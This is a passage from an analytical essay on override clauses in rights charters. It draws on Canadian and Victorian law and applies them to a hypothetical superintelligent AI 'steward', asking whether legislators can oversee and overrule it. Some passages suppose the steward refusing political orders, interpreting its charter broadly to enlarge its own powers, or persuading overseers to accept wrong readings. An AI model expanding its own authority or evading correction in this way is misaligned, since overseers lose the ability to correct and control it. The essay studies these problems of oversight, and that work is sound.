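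Expiry dates do not protect against irreversible acts. A legislature can end a travel ban, but it cannot recall genetically modified mosquitoes that the steward has released to stop a disease, or revive a person the steward has helped to execute. A charter could require two votes for such acts, some weeks apart and, in the gravest cases, with an election between them. But delay can also cause irreversible harm. If the mosquitoes would have stopped an epidemic, people would die while the legislature waited for the second vote.

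### Rights beyond an override

Section 33 cannot override the right to vote, the five-year limit on legislatures or the duty to hold a sitting every year. The Department of Justice Canada explains that the framers attached special importance to the rights they excluded from the section. If a government could cancel elections, it could renew its own overrides indefinitely, and an expiry date would be no safeguard. Section 33 also cannot override Canadians' right to move between provinces or the language rights of French and English speakers. These exclusions protect people whom a provincial majority might want to keep out or assimilate.

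Victoria's Parliament can override any right in the Victorian Charter, even the ban on torture and cruel treatment, which the International Covenant does not allow states to suspend. Doubts about whether Knight's parole law complied with that ban were a main reason for the override in his case. Parliament also exempted this override from the usual five-year expiry, so the law stays outside the Charter until Parliament changes it. Debeljak thinks the exemption was probably unlawful, but nobody has tested it in court. The Victorian Charter is an ordinary statute, so a later statute can generally depart from it, whereas the Canadian limit is part of the constitution and no legislature can depart from it that way.

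Besides elections, a charter would therefore have to protect the override procedure itself from being overridden, including the expiry dates, the required majorities and the duty to publish both readings and overrides.

Somebody must also decide how far each exclusion extends. Ontario's Court of Appeal struck down the province's limits on election advertising despite an override, because it held that the right to vote includes a right to vote in an informed manner. Judges have the last word on rights that section 33 cannot override, so interpreting those rights more broadly gives judges more power.

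The steward would be in the same position. If an election were due during the epidemic, it could interpret the travel ban as interference with campaigning, and the legislature could not override that interpretation. The more broadly the steward interpreted the exclusions, the less the override would cover. Drafters could prevent this by giving disputes over exclusions to a human court, which would create strong-form review on those points, as in Canada, but with people as the final interpreters. Three of the judges in the Bill 21 case also wanted unwritten limits on section 33, and a charter with unwritten limits would leave its interpreter even more room.

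### An override in the wrong hands

Anyone who captures the body that holds an override can also abuse it. Suppose a president wants to arrest opposition leaders and postpone an election indefinitely. The steward runs the transport system, the payment system and much of the police's information technology, and it refuses to help because it interprets the charter as forbidding such help. An enabling override would end that refusal. The president would then have the help of a system more capable than any civil service, and a statute declaring that help lawful.

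Overrides are more dangerous with a steward than with a court. A president who overrules judges still depends on soldiers, police officers and clerks to carry out his orders, and enough of them may refuse, as Ontario's school workers did in 2022. A steward that obeyed every valid override would remove this obstacle. On this argument, a society might be safer if nobody could order the steward to drop its refusals, even if some of its interpretations were wrong.

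A charter could exclude such orders by forbidding any override that authorised the steward to help cancel elections, close the legislature or arrest its members for their politics. But a careful plotter would not ask for any of these openly. An order to suspend certain bank accounts for a public health investigation might disable an opposition party without mentioning it. Broader exclusions would catch more of these tricks, but the human court would have to settle more disputes over what the exclusions mean.

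Sharing the override power among several independent bodies would add protection where exclusions fail. Suppose plotters have a 10 per cent chance of capturing any given body, and each body has an 80 per cent chance of approving a justified override in time. If one body holds the power, the whole system has the same odds. If three bodies must all agree, the chance of capture falls to 0.1 per cent, but a justified override succeeds only 51 per cent of the time. If any two of the three are enough, the chance of capture is about 2.8 per cent and a justified override succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. On these assumptions, requiring two out of three is both safer against capture and more likely to approve a justified override than relying on a single body.

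The calculation assumes the bodies are independent, but often they are not. A party that wins the legislature may also appoint the officials and, in time, the judges. If capturing one body meant capturing them all, three holders would be no safer than one. A panel of citizens chosen by lot, or an assembly elected in a different year by different rules, would be harder to capture through the same election.

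A court could act as a further check. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter proposes a "double override" for the United States, in which the Supreme Court could cancel, by consensus or supermajority, an override passed by Congress. At least ten countries already require more than a bare majority of their top judges to strike down a law. Human judges would have to hold the power to cancel an override, because giving it to the steward would let the steward make the final decision again.

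All these safeguards take time. If infections double every three days, a ten-day wait for a second body's approval means about ten times as many infections when the travel ban begins. A charter could let the government act alone for a few days while the other holders deliberated, but a few days might be enough for a coup. The emergency route would have to be narrow. It might cover restrictions that apply to everyone in an area, including ministers, and exclude anything aimed at named people, the media or the armed forces. Even then, a general travel ban could keep protesters away from the capital.

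The objection is therefore strongest against an override that one body can use quickly for any purpose. It is much weaker against overrides that only stop the steward from coercing people, because a captured legislature gains little from a steward that does less. Drafters could let any one of several bodies restrain the steward, but require at least two to permit something it had refused.

### Who may change an AI's charter today

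AI companies already write charters for their models, but they have not divided power in this way. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude that covers its mainline, general-purpose models. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* (Mor, Abend and colleagues) describes an 84-page document whose primary audience is Claude itself. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) distinguishes between making a model follow clear rules and cultivating its judgment, and generally favours judgment.

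Claude is therefore the first interpreter of the constitution. Where the text is unclear, Anthropic asks Claude to use the reading that makes the whole document most coherent, taking into account the wording, Anthropic's explanations and Claude's understanding of the company's intentions. Anthropic can also issue more specific guidelines. *Claude's new constitution* says that these guidelines should never conflict with the constitution, but it names no outside body to decide whether they do. Under the constitution, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say on questions of safety and oversight.

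Anthropic also decides when the text changes. It consulted outside experts and earlier Claude models, according to The Decoder, and it calls the constitution a "living document". In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the text does not address who is in charge of changes or must approve them. He thinks it is far too early to make the document hard to amend. His preferred alternative would be close to weak-form review. Anthropic would promise to ask the constitution's main author, Amanda Askell, and the latest version of Claude Opus about every change, and to say publicly if it overrides either of them.

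OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which ranks instructions by who gives them. In the version of late 2025, the highest rules came from OpenAI alone, and neither developers nor users could override them. If two of these rules conflicted, the model was to default to inaction. Inaction is a cautious default for a chatbot, but a steward running the transport system in an epidemic could cause deaths by doing nothing. OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people on the document in 2025 and adopted some of their suggestions, but the company chose which ones.

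Companies can also change how a model behaves without amending its charter. Lawfare notes that system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, can change rapidly, and that Anthropic publishes its own while other companies keep theirs private. A company could use an unpublished prompt to reverse a model's reading of its charter without the public seeing either the reading or its reversal.

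To guard against capture, Anthropic's constitution tells Claude never to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate and extreme power. Company staff cannot lift this ban by instructing Claude. But Anthropic can rewrite the document and train a new model on it, and no law requires a vote or the consent of a second body. Victoria's Parliament had similar power over the five-year limit on overrides in the Victorian Charter, which it set aside in the same statute that overrode the rights.

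## Constitutional dialogue and the case for letting the less expert body decide

An override clause gives the final decision to people who usually know less law than the judges they overrule. The gap would be much wider with a superintelligent steward, whose overseers would know less than it does about almost everything. The main arguments for weak-form review depend on assumptions about how well courts and legislatures reason about rights, and some of these may not hold when the interpreter is superintelligent.

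### What Hogg and Bushell counted

The Canadian debate began with the complaint that unelected judges had taken too much power from elected legislators. Hogg and Bushell (1997), in *The Charter Dialogue between Courts and Legislatures*, answered that a ruling against a law seldom ends the matter, because the legislature can usually pass a new law that reverses, modifies or avoids the ruling. They called this exchange a dialogue. Scholars now use "constitutional dialogue" for the wider theory that courts and legislatures settle the meaning of rights by responding to one another.

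Hogg and Bushell collected 65 cases in which a court had struck down a law under the Canadian Charter, and looked up what the legislature did next. They counted any legislative action as dialogue. By that measure, legislatures responded in 52 cases, or 80 per cent. They amended the law in 44 cases and repealed the offending provision in seven, and in the remaining case Saskatchewan used section 33. Most acted quickly, with 39 responses coming within two years of the ruling or before the final appeal was over.

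Legislatures have this much room mainly because section 1 of the Canadian Charter permits "reasonable limits" on rights. Laws that fail this test nearly always fail because they restrict a right more than their purpose requires, and the judges explain what a milder law would look like. After the Supreme Court struck down a ban on tobacco advertising in 1995, Parliament passed a narrower one within two years. It prohibited advertisements that linked smoking to a glamorous lifestyle but let manufacturers inform adult smokers about their brands. Equality rulings also leave legislators a choice. When a Nova Scotia court held that the province could not pay family benefits to single mothers and refuse them to single fathers, the province could have ended the benefits for everyone, but it chose to include the fathers.

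Legislatures cannot always respond to a ruling by redrafting the law. In 1985 the Supreme Court found that the purpose of the federal Lord's Day Act was to make people observe the Christian Sabbath, and because that purpose was itself unconstitutional, no new draft could save the law. In other cases politics prevents a new law. When the court struck down the criminal law on abortion in 1988, it suggested that a less restrictive law might survive, but the bill that followed failed on a tied vote in the Senate. Hogg and Bushell treated such cases as exceptions and concluded that the democratic objection to judicial review under the Canadian Charter "cannot be sustained".

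Many disputes with a steward could end the way the tobacco case did. Suppose the legislature banned all travel between cities during an epidemic, and the steward objected that the ban confined people more than the epidemic required. The steward could suggest an exemption for medical journeys that would resolve its objection, and the legislature could add the exemption without having to override the steward. But if the legislature always accepted such suggestions, it would decide only the goals of its policies and leave the means to the steward.

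### Dialogue or monologue

Critics doubted that a legislature is in dialogue with a court when it does what the court told it to do. In *Six Degrees of Dialogue*, Manfredi and Kelly (1999) re-examined only the Supreme Court rulings in the original study, leaving out the lower-court cases, most of which Hogg and Bushell had found through Hogg's own textbook. They also counted a new statute only once if it responded to several rulings, which left 36 cases. In 12 of them the legislature amended the offending provision after the ruling, and Manfredi and Kelly accepted only these as genuine dialogue. In another 11 it repealed the provision or replaced the whole Act, which they thought bordered on "Charter ventriloquism".

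These categories sort responses by form and can miss their content. Manfredi and Kelly count Quebec's amendment of its rules on English-language schooling as genuine dialogue, although the province had no lawful alternative and took nine years to comply. They exclude the tobacco law because Parliament replaced the old Act instead of amending it, yet Parliament kept much of what it wanted. The political scientist Matthew Hennigar has pointed out the deeper difficulty that genuine agreement and grudging compliance look the same from outside.

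Later researchers therefore looked for responses that departed from what the court had prescribed. The table shows how much the result depends on the definition.

| Rulings | What counts as dialogue | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 65 cases collected by Hogg and Bushell | Any legislative action | 80% |
| 36 Supreme Court cases recounted by Manfredi and Kelly | Amending the provision after the ruling | 33% |
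| 69 Supreme Court cases from 1982 to 2009, studied by Emmett Macfarlane | A response that departs at least partly from the ruling | 17% |
| 30 Supreme Court cases from 2010 to 2023 | Any legislative action | 73% |
| The same 30 cases | A response that departs at least partly from the ruling | 7% |

Only two of the 30 most recent rulings met with real disagreement, both times from the federal Parliament. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down restrictions that made sex work more dangerous, such as the ban on brothels, and Parliament responded by making it a crime to buy sex. In 2015 the court struck down the ban on assisted dying and called for doctors to assess each patient individually. Parliament instead excluded everyone whose natural death was not reasonably foreseeable. A Quebec judge rejected that limit in 2019, and Parliament removed it two years later. In both disputes, most of the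 interest groups that addressed the Supreme Court wanted to keep at least part of the old law, so legislators who disagreed with the judges had organised allies and ready-made arguments.

Hogg and Bushell, who had by then changed her name to Thornton, answered their critics in *A Reply on "Charter Dialogue Revisited"* (Hogg, Thornton and Wright, 2007). They reported that the pattern of 1997 had continued in 23 later cases. They said that dialogue describes what legislatures do after a ruling and does not justify judicial review, and that they would consider dropping the word. This position is hard to reconcile with the original article, which used the same kind of count to dismiss the democratic objection.

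The reply also defended the claim that Canada has weaker judicial review than the United States. Petter (2007), in *Taking Dialogue Theory Much too Seriously*, denied that frequent legislative responses were evidence of this. Hogg and colleagues conceded that American states also re-enact laws that judges have struck down, including death penalty statutes, and that nobody had made a comparable count there. They relied mainly on section 33, although only one response in their records, Quebec's sign law, had used it. They predicted that Canadian politicians would become less reluctant to use it if judges ever threatened a policy that the public cherished. Overrides have increased since 2018, which partly supports their prediction.

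The Canadian counts are good evidence that legislatures can usually keep a policy after losing in court, but poor evidence that legislators dispute what a right means. Hogg and Bushell accepted from the start that legislatures have to obey the court on what the constitution requires. Overriding a steward's reading is a dispute about meaning, so the 7 per cent in the last row is the more relevant figure, though it comes from disagreements with human judges.

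### When legislators leave rights to the interpreter

Judicial review can lead legislators to choose a less effective policy because it is easier to defend in court. Tushnet called this "policy distortion" in a 1995 article that Manfredi and Kelly rely on. He also worried about "democratic debilitation," in which legislators and voters stop working out for themselves what rights require because they expect the courts to do it.

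Canadian practice offers some support for both concerns. In five of the 36 cases Manfredi and Kelly examined, the legislature amended the law before the Supreme Court had ruled. They take this as a sign that even the threat of defeat may distort policy. Hogg and Bushell noticed that new statutes often described their aims in phrases from the court's test, such as "pressing and substantial". They welcomed this "Charter-speak" as proof that legislators were taking part in the dialogue, but officials who wanted only to get a law past the judges would use the same phrases.

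Legislators have sometimes shown more independence. In 1995 the Supreme Court upheld a rule that taxed child support as the income of the parent who received it. Parliament changed the rule anyway, after the case drew attention to the hardship it could cause. In 1994 the court had held that a man accused of sexual assault could plead extreme drunkenness as a defence. After a public outcry, Parliament passed a law that largely restored the rule the court had rejected, with a long preamble about intoxication and violence against women and children. The court struck down that law in 2022, and Parliament replaced it with one that complied with the ruling.

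A steward could cause more debilitation than any court. Canadian officials have to guess what judges will say about a bill, which at least makes them think about the right. Someone drafting a bill could get a steward's view within minutes and revise the text until the steward had no objection. Every bill would then reach the legislature already adapted to the steward's readings. The steward would issue no adverse readings and the legislature would override nothing, which an observer might mistake for agreement between them.

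Requiring legislators to hear the steward before any override would worsen this problem if they had not yet formed an opinion. A charter could have a committee publish its own view of the clause before the steward gives its reading, so that the legislature has two views to compare. The committee might write something perfunctory, but legislators would find it harder to forget that the question was theirs to answer.

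### Why legislatures should have the last word over courts

In *The Core of the Case against Judicial Review* (2006), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron starts his defense of legislatures from disagreement about rights. He imagines a society with working elections and courts, where most citizens care about rights but disagree in good faith about what those rights require. People can disagree about abortion or hate speech while all taking rights seriously, and somebody has to settle such questions.

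Waldron thinks judges have no clear advantage in finding the right answer. Their training directs them to texts and precedents, while legislators can argue about the moral question itself. Judges also disagree about rights much as other people do, and they too settle disagreements by majority vote, but among far fewer people. If neither body is clearly more likely to be right, he argues, the one with the fairer procedure should have the final say, and a legislature is fairer because elections give every citizen an equal say in choosing it. He was arguing against strong-form review, in which he included Canada's system because its legislatures so seldom used section 33. His argument is compatible with a court that only advises, provided legislators really can reject the advice.

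Rosalind Dixon gives courts a larger part. Her paper *The Supreme Court of Canada, Charter Dialogue, and Deference* defends a middle path between judicial and legislative supremacy, in which courts counter blockages in the legislative process that keep people from enjoying their rights, then defer to a reasonable legislative reply. In other work she distinguishes blind spots, where legislators fail to see how a law will affect somebody, from inertia, where many of them would support a change but never get round to making it. Nova Scotia's exclusion of single fathers looks like a blind spot. Judges can notice such problems because they hear from people whom a law has hurt, and a full legislative timetable is no grounds for them to postpone a case. Judges also make mistakes, which the legislature can correct in its reply.

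These arguments rest on different premises about competence. Waldron's works only if judges are not clearly better than legislators at deciding what rights require. Dixon's argument allows judges to be better at some things, but it requires that the two institutions make different mistakes and that each can recognise some of the other's.

### An interpreter that is usually right

A superintelligent steward would make both premises harder to defend, as some invented figures show. Suppose that each disputed clause has two possible readings, one of them correct, and that a legislature picks the correct one 70 per cent of the time, a court 75 per cent and a steward 99 per cent. Suppose also that their errors are independent. Over 1,000 questions, the legislature and the court would disagree 400 times, and the legislature would be right in 175 of those disputes. The legislature and the steward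 would disagree 304 times, and the legislature would be right in seven.

A legislature that overrode the court whenever they disagreed would therefore be wrong slightly more often than right, which might be acceptable for the sake of democratic control. If it treated the steward the same way, nearly 98 per cent of its overrides would be mistakes. That is a strong reason to use an override sparingly, but a weaker reason not to have one, because the seven cases in which the steward was wrong might include its most dangerous readings.

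The steward's accuracy would probably also vary with the subject. Suppose a flaw in its training inclined it to favour its own powers, so that it read clauses about them correctly only 60 per cent of the time. The legislature would then be right in about 61 per cent of disputes over those clauses, even though it was no better at interpretation than before. Legislators have the most reason to trust their own judgment when the steward's reading enlarges what it may do, as in the dispute over electronic travel limits.

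Dixon's argument about the legislature's failings becomes stronger with a steward, which could examine every law for people the drafters had forgotten without waiting for one of them to sue. Her argument that legislators can correct the reviewer's mistakes becomes weaker, since the steward would make fewer mistakes and legislators would find them harder to spot. Legislators would still know some things the steward didn't, particularly how their constituents experienced a restriction, though the steward could ask those people too.

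Dixon's rule that courts should defer to a reasonable legislative reply also needs to change. Canadian judges decide for themselves whether a reply is reasonable. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on voting by prisoners serving two years or more, which Parliament had enacted after losing a case about a wider ban. Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin wrote that dialogue should not become a rule of "if at first you don't succeed, try, try again". If a charter let the steward assess replies in this way, the steward would have the last word.

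The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that large groups of people who think differently from one another can outperform individual experts, however capable. If she is right, comparing the steward with an average legislator would underrate the legislature. But her argument concerns differences among human minds. Rost (2026) notes in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that it leaves open whether such a group could outperform an agent with a different kind of ability.

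### Choosing values and predicting what people would endorse

The figures above are based on the assumption that each clause has a correct reading. Waldron's argument still largely holds if interpretation includes a choice between values. The steward may know exactly how many lives the electronic travel limits would save and how many family visits they would prevent, but those numbers do not determine whether a ban on confinement should protect the visits. If the drafters never considered the question, someone has to decide how much freedom of movement the clause protects. The steward's forecasts can inform that decision, but they do not give the steward a greater right to make it.

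However, one could define the correct reading as the one people would endorse after careful reflection. Interpreting the clause would then mean predicting what they would endorse, and the steward might do this better than any legislature or the citizens themselves. Voters might change their minds about the travel limits if they heard every argument. If the steward could foresee this, an override that followed their present opinion would go against what they would want on reflection. Waldron's claim that the interpreter has no better access to the answer would then fail for questions of value too.

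It would fail only if there were one result of reflection to predict. People who first hear from bereaved families may reach a different conclusion from people who first hear from residents of a closed district. Somebody has to decide which information people receive, how long they deliberate and whether they do so alone or in a group. Each of those decisions can favour one answer, so defining careful reflection also involves choosing between values. If the steward set the conditions, it could pick ones that supported its own reading without making any false predictions.

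Predicting what people would decide is also different from having them decide. If a pollster could forecast elections perfectly, most people would still want to vote, partly because voting is how they authorise a government and can later remove it. A forecast of what they would endorse gives them no similar control, and they could not check it without holding the debate it was supposed to replace. The steward could still publish its prediction, and legislators should take it seriously when they expect to regret an override. People might even decide, after reflection, to let the steward settle certain questions. Its authority would then come from their decision, and they could withdraw that authority.

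### Being right and having the right to decide

The philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing more than others does not entitle someone to rule them, and he calls the inference that it does the expert/boss fallacy. Superior knowledge gives others a reason to listen, but they can reasonably ask why it should also oblige them to obey. Part of his case is that people disagree about who counts as an expert on moral questions, and that nobody should have to submit to a ruler whose claim to wisdom they could reasonably reject.

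In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court drew a similar line for software. It let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It also required warnings about the program's limitations. As Rost observes, this distinction between adviser and decision-maker is workable when judges can still assess a case independently. It would be harder to maintain if the adviser understood every case far better than the judge.

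Estlund's point rebuts one argument for the steward's supremacy, but it does not show that a legislature should be supreme instead. Courts with strong-form review get their power from a constitution, not from a claim that judges are wise. Citizens could likewise vote in a referendum to adopt a charter that gives the steward the final say, and its authority would then not rest on its expertise. Estlund also requires democratic procedures to tend to do better than chance, so his view would lend little support to a legislature that decided on overrides in a panic.

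Philip Pettit's republican theory gives a more direct reason for keeping an override. As Rost summarises it, people are free only if nobody has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere with them arbitrarily, whether or not anyone uses that capacity. A kind steward that could close every road would still dominate people who depended on its kindness. This argument doesn't depend on whether the legislature is more competent than the steward. It does require the override to give people real control, and a power that nobody dared to use wouldn't provide it.

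Joseph Raz's account of authority, by contrast, can support deferring to the steward. He holds that an authority is legitimate when people better follow the reasons that already apply to them by obeying its directives than by relying on their own judgment. A legislature in an epidemic has reasons to save lives and protect liberty, so if accepting the steward's readings would serve both better, it has good grounds to accept them. Raz adds that a legitimate directive should replace a person's own assessment rather than count as one more consideration. With the invented figures, for example, a legislature that overrode the steward at every disagreement would reduce the accuracy of the final reading from 99 per cent to its own 70.

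But Raz's theory leaves more room for overrides than this suggests. He thinks an authority's scope depends on the subject and on the person, so the steward could deserve deference on how a disease spreads but none on the extent of its own powers. He also exempts matters that are more important to decide for oneself than to decide well, such as whom to marry. How much liberty a people should give up in an emergency may be another such matter. Finally, Raz allows that some mistakes are clear enough to recognise without redoing the authority's work, as when someone adds up whole numbers and gets a fraction. If the steward read "the steward shall not confine any person" as permission to lock people in their homes, legislators could see the mistake without knowing any epidemiology.

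### Whether government requires comparable minds

Rost doubts that any arrangement of this kind can work once the difference in ability is large enough. He argues that theories of government have always assumed that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar minds. Citizens can demand reasons because they can follow them, and contest abuses of power because they can recognise them. He tests this by imagining a superintelligent AI with a constitutionally limited mandate, which people must periodically renew and may override. He assumes the AI at least tries to carry out its mandate.

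Rost evaluates this arrangement on six dimensions: its legitimacy, its accountability, whether people can correct or shut down the AI, whether they are free from domination, whether the AI's mandate stays within bounds, and whether the wider system could survive its failure. He finds structural failures on four. He thinks better institutions might solve two of these by limiting the AI's mandate and making the system more resilient. He thinks the other two need new political theory, because people cannot endorse reasons they cannot understand, and they cannot effectively contest an agent that will always be more capable than they are.

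Rost's comparison with central banks shows how the difference in ability undermines oversight. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question its governor, check inflation against the target and appoint someone else. Each check can work when another is weak. Under what Rost calls radical asymmetry, they all fail together, because each depends on overseers who can evaluate the agent independently. Looking at results does not solve the problem, because the AI's actions would change the conditions against which people judged its record. The AI might also be the only one able to tell whether their measures of success captured what they cared about.

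Part of this conclusion follows from Rost's definition of a radical asymmetry as one that degrades checks that work for existing institutions. The definition doesn't settle whether a particular steward would be that far beyond its overseers, and the answer could differ from one task to another. Legislators might be unable to evaluate its model of the disease but quite able to evaluate its claim that "confine" refers only to locked rooms.

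Rost distinguishes reasoning that is opaque, because people lack the tools to inspect it, from reasoning that is incomprehensible even to someone who can see all of it. He expects a superintelligent AI's reasoning to be incomprehensible, since an AI restricted to thoughts people could follow would lose its advantage. But people can sometimes check an answer they could never have found. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number may take enormous effort, but multiplying them to check the result is easy. Likewise, the steward could discover an interpretation by methods nobody understands and defend it with an argument from the clause's words and purpose that citizens can assess. This works less well when the argument depends on a forecast. If the steward reads the clause narrowly because a broad reading would lead to 50,000 deaths, people can judge the principle behind that choice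 but have to trust the steward's estimate of the deaths.

Rival AI systems might help legislators check the steward's forecast by looking for errors and explaining them in terms legislators understand. Rost considers a single superintelligent agent but acknowledges that several with different objectives could restrain one another. Even if the rival systems were independent of the steward, people would still need a way to choose between two experts they could not evaluate directly.

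Overriding the steward is also less demanding for legislators than holding it accountable in Rost's sense, because they need only decide that it should stop, not judge how well it has performed. Rost's own test is that using an override should not require abilities that the body holding it lacks, and a vote to lift the electronic travel limits passes. Legislators who voted this way without understanding the steward's reasons might well make the epidemic worse, but they would still have made the decision themselves.

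## Whether people will contest an AI's readings

Legislators can vote to lift the steward's electronic travel limits without understanding its model of the epidemic, but somebody has to object first. Suppose the steward publishes 1,000 readings in a year and the legislature overrides none. Supporters of the arrangement could say the readings were good, while critics could say nobody dared to challenge them or nobody understood them. The number of overrides would fit all three explanations.

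### Four reasons for leaving a reading alone

Legislators may leave a reading in place because they agree with it, can't follow its reasoning, fear blame for rejecting it, or find the override procedure too much work. Their agreement isn't a problem if the steward is right and they could have disagreed. But a steward more persuasive than the chatbots in the 2025 experiment on political opinions could also persuade them to accept wrong readings.

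People who cannot follow an AI's reading cannot object to anything specific in it. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, points out that they can still approve it, since approving an AI's output doesn't require understanding it. Publishing the AI's reasons may not help, because in experiments he cites, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. In one study of language models, people got better at telling good answers from bad when they had a source they could check or an inconsistency they could notice. A long justification of the steward's reading of "confine" might therefore win legislators' votes without helping them judge the reading.

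Fear of blame can deter legislators from contesting a reading even when they are fairly sure the steward is wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites psychological research in which people judged harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, even when the outcomes were the same. Voting to lift the travel limits is an action that voters can trace, unlike leaving a doubtful reading alone. The stigma of using section 33 similarly deterred most Canadian governments for decades.

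Even a little extra work can discourage people from correcting a machine. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions they believed came from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. Overriding a steward would take a bill, a debate and perhaps a written answer to its reasoning.

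To tell these reasons apart, an observer would need more than a count of overrides. The table suggests a test for each.

| Reason for not overriding | Possible test | Result that would point to this reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Legislators write their own reading before they see the steward's | The two usually match |
| Reasoning too hard to follow | Legislators predict how the steward would read the clause for a slightly different measure | They often predict wrongly |
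| Fear of blame | A secret ballot on the same question as a recorded vote | More legislators favour an override in secret |
| Cost of the procedure | A trial period with a simpler procedure | Overrides become more common |

Lumbroso proposes something close to the prediction test. He would score the record of an AI's decisions by whether a second reader can use it to predict what the AI does when circumstances change. The tests in the table would not separate the reasons perfectly. For instance, a simpler procedure might also reduce the fear of blame by making an override seem less momentous.

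### Experts who changed correct answers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. It includes acting on bad advice and missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it. A legislature could accept a steward's wrong reading, or overlook a doubtful one that the steward never announced. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers first documented this bias in settings such as aviation, and have since found it in medical diagnosis and other decisions made with AI. Its strength seems to vary with the task, the design of the system and how accountable people are for the result.

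Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 people who work in pathology, most with more than 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates shown. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, a level that matters for one kind of DNA test. The AI was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

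The participants made 560 estimates with the AI's help. In 38 of them, about 7 per cent, someone who had been on the right side of the threshold two weeks earlier followed the AI to the wrong side. In another 29, the AI led someone from the wrong side to the right one. The 7 per cent is out of all the estimates, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate among the AI's errors must have been higher. But nobody repeated the task without the AI, and some people might have crossed the threshold on a second attempt anyway.

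The AI made the estimates more accurate overall, and it also influenced them strongly. In the researchers' statistical model, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.44 in a participant's final estimate, and the participant's own earlier figure had a weight of 0.55. Under a ten-second limit, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48. The limit did not make harmful changes more frequent, but the resulting wrong answers were off by about 28 percentage points on average instead of 19. More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Legislators voting on a reading in an epidemic would also be short of time, and few of them would have spent 15 years interpreting the charter.

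Relying on a machine can also weaken the skill people need to disagree with it. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours on their own had dropped by 6 per cent three months after they began using AI support. Legislators might likewise become worse at interpreting the charter, although one clinical study is weak evidence that they would.

### Cadets and judges who kept to their own

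Other studies have found people willing to ignore a machine. Even Rosbach and colleagues note that their experts seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first estimates.

Kahn and colleagues showed pictures of aircraft to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and asked them whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. After they answered, the cadets usually received a suggestion, which they were told came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The suggestion was right or wrong at random. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university, taken from a 2022 survey of nine countries.

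In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong suggestion in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. By the researchers' count, both groups rejected correct advice far more often, cadets in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent.

The figures for rejecting correct advice probably overstate how stubborn people were, because they seem to include trials in which the cadet already agreed with the AI. With five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, 236 cadets would produce about 524 trials, close to the 516 the researchers analysed. If so, a cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, heard the same answer from the AI and kept it was counted as rejecting good advice. The figures for accepting wrong advice look too low because the advice was correct in about half the trials. When the researchers considered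 only trials with wrong advice, their model estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent.

Rejecting good advice can still be disastrous. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

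Evidence from real decisions comes from American courts, many of which give judges risk scores such as COMPAS. These scores predict reoffending, and some also predict whether a defendant will miss a court date. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research on them, including the first randomised trial in working courts, with a sample of 1,891. In the trial, judges who saw the score's recommendation followed it 70 per cent of the time, and their error rates about reoffending did not differ significantly from those in cases decided without it. Another study found that the scores' influence on sentencing in Virginia faded over the years. *Man and Machine* finds no sign so far that judges rely on the scores too much.

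The judges had good reasons to use their own judgment. A common measure of a risk score is the chance that it ranks someone who reoffended above someone who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Six pretrial scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. Judges also see things that a score leaves out, such as remorse. In a study of 62 judges, some made better decisions than the algorithm, apparently because they picked out the relevant details in the case file. Others did worse, partly because they jailed people with out-of-state addresses, although such addresses predicted little. A steward would be far more accurate than these scores and would miss fewer relevant details, so legislators would have less reason than the judges to trust their own judgment.

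### An adviser that nobody can check

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the steward's case by using questions that most people cannot answer alone. Each of the 192 participants received four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They first gave their own answer, then questioned an older OpenAI chatbot, which they knew was right most of the time but not always. The chatbot had correctly answered exactly three of each participant's four questions when the researchers asked it directly beforehand.

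Talking to the chatbot raised participants' accuracy from 55 to 71 per cent. They would have reached 75 per cent by accepting its original answers. They ended up right on 72 of the 192 questions that the chatbot had got wrong. But the chatbot had got three times as many questions right, and the overall figures imply that participants ended up without the right answer on about 18 per cent of them.

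In 40 of the 72 conversations, participants with no expertise in the subject caught the chatbot's mistakes by finding contradictions in what it told them or by piecing together the right answer from several replies. In 20 others, the chatbot gave the right answer during the conversation, so there was no mistake left to catch. The first result is encouraging, but cross-examination would be less useful against a steward that rarely contradicted itself. Online research may not help either, because in a second study by the same researchers, participants who did it became more confident in an AI's answers even when those answers were wrong.

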